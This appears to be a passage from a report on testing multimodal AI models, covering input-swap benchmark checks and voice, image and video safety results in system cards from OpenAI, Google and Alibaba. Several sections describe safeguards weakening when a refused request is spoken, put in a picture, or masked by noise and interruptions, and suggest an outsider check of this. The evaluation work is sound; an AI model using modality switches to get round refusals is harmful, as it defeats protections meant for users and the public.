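Swapping a model's input for an unrelated one can show that the model uses that type of input, which removing it can't show. *EngIntervene* (2026) gave five models engineering questions with images that belonged to other questions. Scores fell 4 to 20 points below those with no image, because the models described components from the wrong pictures. The models were therefore using the images, even though they could answer some questions without them.

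An outsider can copy the procedure in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), which runs every question four times: with everything, without the question, without the image, and with only the answer options. Adding a fifth run with a swapped image would be worthwhile, as would counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Benchmark designers can go further and train a model on the text of their own test to find patterns that give answers away. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) used this method to clean up a test of spatial reasoning in video, and a trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%.

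### Safety tests in the new modality

A model that refuses a typed request may comply when someone says it aloud or puts it in a picture. For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech and scored transcripts of the replies. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. The difference is small, but it raises the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 7%.

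OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech doesn't cover background noise, people talking over one another or unusual intonation. The omission is serious because the company had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. It published no measurements of the effect.

The card has more detail on the risks specific to voice. OpenAI added a classifier to block any voice other than GPT-4o's presets, and it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and the model correctly handled 83% of the requests it should answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, up from 70%.

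OpenAI ran most of its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in text. This is defensible because a model's knowledge of biology is the same whether the user types or speaks. Persuasion depends on the voice, and OpenAI tested it separately with more than 3,800 people. Conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) improves on this by using real recordings from users who agreed to share them. The tests concentrate on cases that the previous voice models handled badly. GPT-Live generally did as well or better, although its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that OpenAI says isn't statistically significant. However, OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio and then generates the response, so the model may have received only the transcript. A second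 set of tests clearly used audio, but the speech was again synthetic.

Specialist testers also tried impersonation, speaker identification and distorted audio on GPT-Live. OpenAI reports that the model followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, but gives no scores like those for GPT-4o. On 31 July, three weeks after launch, the company added an inaudible watermark to supported audio, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). A watermark can help trace a fake recording but doesn't stop anyone from making one.

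Google publishes less about safety in these modalities. Its card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has three sets of audio capability scores but no safety scores for voice. For catastrophic risks, Google DeepMind relies on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same argument is reasonable here for what the model knows, but it doesn't cover how the model handles spoken requests or whether it identifies speakers.

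Realistic video has the weakest published evidence. Gemini Omni Flash can alter what a person says in an existing video. Google DeepMind has restricted this ability while it studies the risks, and it watermarks the model's output. The model's card describes safety testing in general terms but doesn't report how often the model produces a convincing video of a real person. Google also postponed publishing the capability results until it offers the model to developers, although the public could already use the model in the Gemini app and on YouTube.

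Alibaba offers voice imitation as a feature of Qwen3.5-Omni. Users can supply a voice sample for the model to copy, and Qwen Team reports how closely the copies match. OpenAI would count a close match to an unapproved voice as a failure. The main text of the Qwen3.5-Omni report has no section on safety. The earlier report's table of voice benchmarks does include one relevant figure, a score of 99.3% for Qwen3-Omni on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

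| Model | Voice imitation | Identifying speakers | Harmful spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Scores | Scores | Scores, using synthetic speech |
| GPT-Live | Tested, no scores | Tested, no scores | Scores, using real and synthetic speech |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | No results | No results | No results |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Speech editing restricted | No results | No results |
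| Qwen3.5-Omni | Offered as a feature | No results | No separate score |

For harmful requests made through images, the evidence may be in a different document. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI says it found no new risks from images beyond those in its earlier cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on vision. OpenAI also publishes cards for individual voice and image products, and its *Deployment safety* page lists recent ones for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6. Outsiders can do a small check by choosing a mild request that the model refuses in text, then testing whether it also refuses the request when it is spoken or photographed on paper.

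### Announced, previewed or delivered

The following criteria apply to one modality in one direction, for a named version, group of users and region.

| Status | Who can use it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Nobody outside the company can try it with their own material | A statement, a demonstration or the company's own test results |
| Previewed | Users the company selects, or anyone if the company labels it a preview | Outsiders have made it work with their own material |
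| Delivered | Everyone in the stated group | Current documentation lists it, and independent users can repeat the result |

Anyone repeating a reported result for an input modality should also test what happens when the input is removed or swapped. If the answers don't change on questions that depend on the input, the modality hasn't been delivered, even if the documentation lists it. For an output modality, users should be able to produce new examples, not just play the company's. A product that chains separate models together can meet these criteria, but a language model within it that receives only a transcript of the audio does not.

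Safety needs a separate entry because companies sometimes deliver a modality without publishing safety tests of it. Recording "Delivered, no safety results published" is more informative than refusing to call the product delivered.

By these criteria, Google had delivered Gemini Omni Flash's video output to users of the Gemini app in May 2026, but had only announced it for developers. Google had also only announced the ability to change people's speech, although the model could already do it. OpenAI delivered GPT-Live's speech to ChatGPT users in July, but had still only promised live video with the new model.
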